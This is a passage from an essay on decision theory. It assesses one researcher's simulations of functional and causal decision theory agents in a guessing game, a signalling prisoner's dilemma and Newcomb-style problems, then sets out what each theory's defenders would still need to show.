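Topper's third game asks each agent to guess two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100. FDT agents take into account that other FDT agents will guess the same number, and they hit the target in the first round with 21.05, while CDT agents guess 23.68. The population settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. However, Topper programmed the CDT agents to ignore one another's guesses, which he admits makes their reasoning rather shallow. A CDT agent can forecast what other CDT agents will guess, so these results are weak evidence about CDT itself.

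The prisoner's dilemma is more informative, but the signal weakens the conclusion because it reveals an opponent's type, not its choice. FDT agents reward other FDT agents for being FDT agents. An unconditional cooperator treats FDT agents at least as well as they treat one another, yet they usually defect against it. By Yudkowsky and Soares's own standard, this is close to an unfair problem, because the payoff depends on the agent's decision theory as well as its behaviour. Any group whose members could recognise one another and cooperated only among themselves would spread in the same way, whatever reasoning they used.

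The agents also can't fake their signals. A defector that gave off the FDT signal would average 9.4 against FDT agents, while FDT agents average 6.7 against one another. If such impostors became common, FDT agents would stop trusting the signal and defect.

Topper hopes the simulations will replace philosophical argument about transparent boxes with an empirical answer. But causal decision theorists already agree that people who leave the $1,000 tend to end up richer. The simulations confirm this and show roughly how accurate the predictions have to be. They can't show whether these people chose well once they saw a full box, because natural selection, like Schwarz's engineer, works on whole policies.

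### What would win the point

A causal decision theorist needs a reason to go to Damascus or Aleppo rather than Olympus that doesn't just repeat CDT's way of supposing. Saying that the climber "could have" survived by going elsewhere isn't enough, since this is true only on the supposition in dispute. The theorist also needs a principled account of when an agent should treat her next move as a choice and when as something to predict, because the theorist's verdict on the coin depends on it.

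A functional decision theorist needs a rule that says which facts change when a function's output changes. The rule should give clear answers about calculators and computer programs before anyone applies it to predictors, and it should choose between the two models of the psychopath button without looking at the payoffs. She also needs a definition of fairness that someone could apply without knowing which theory wins. Even with both, she would have to explain why a victim who already has the blackmailer's letter should care about the average result for people with her policy, most of whom never received one.
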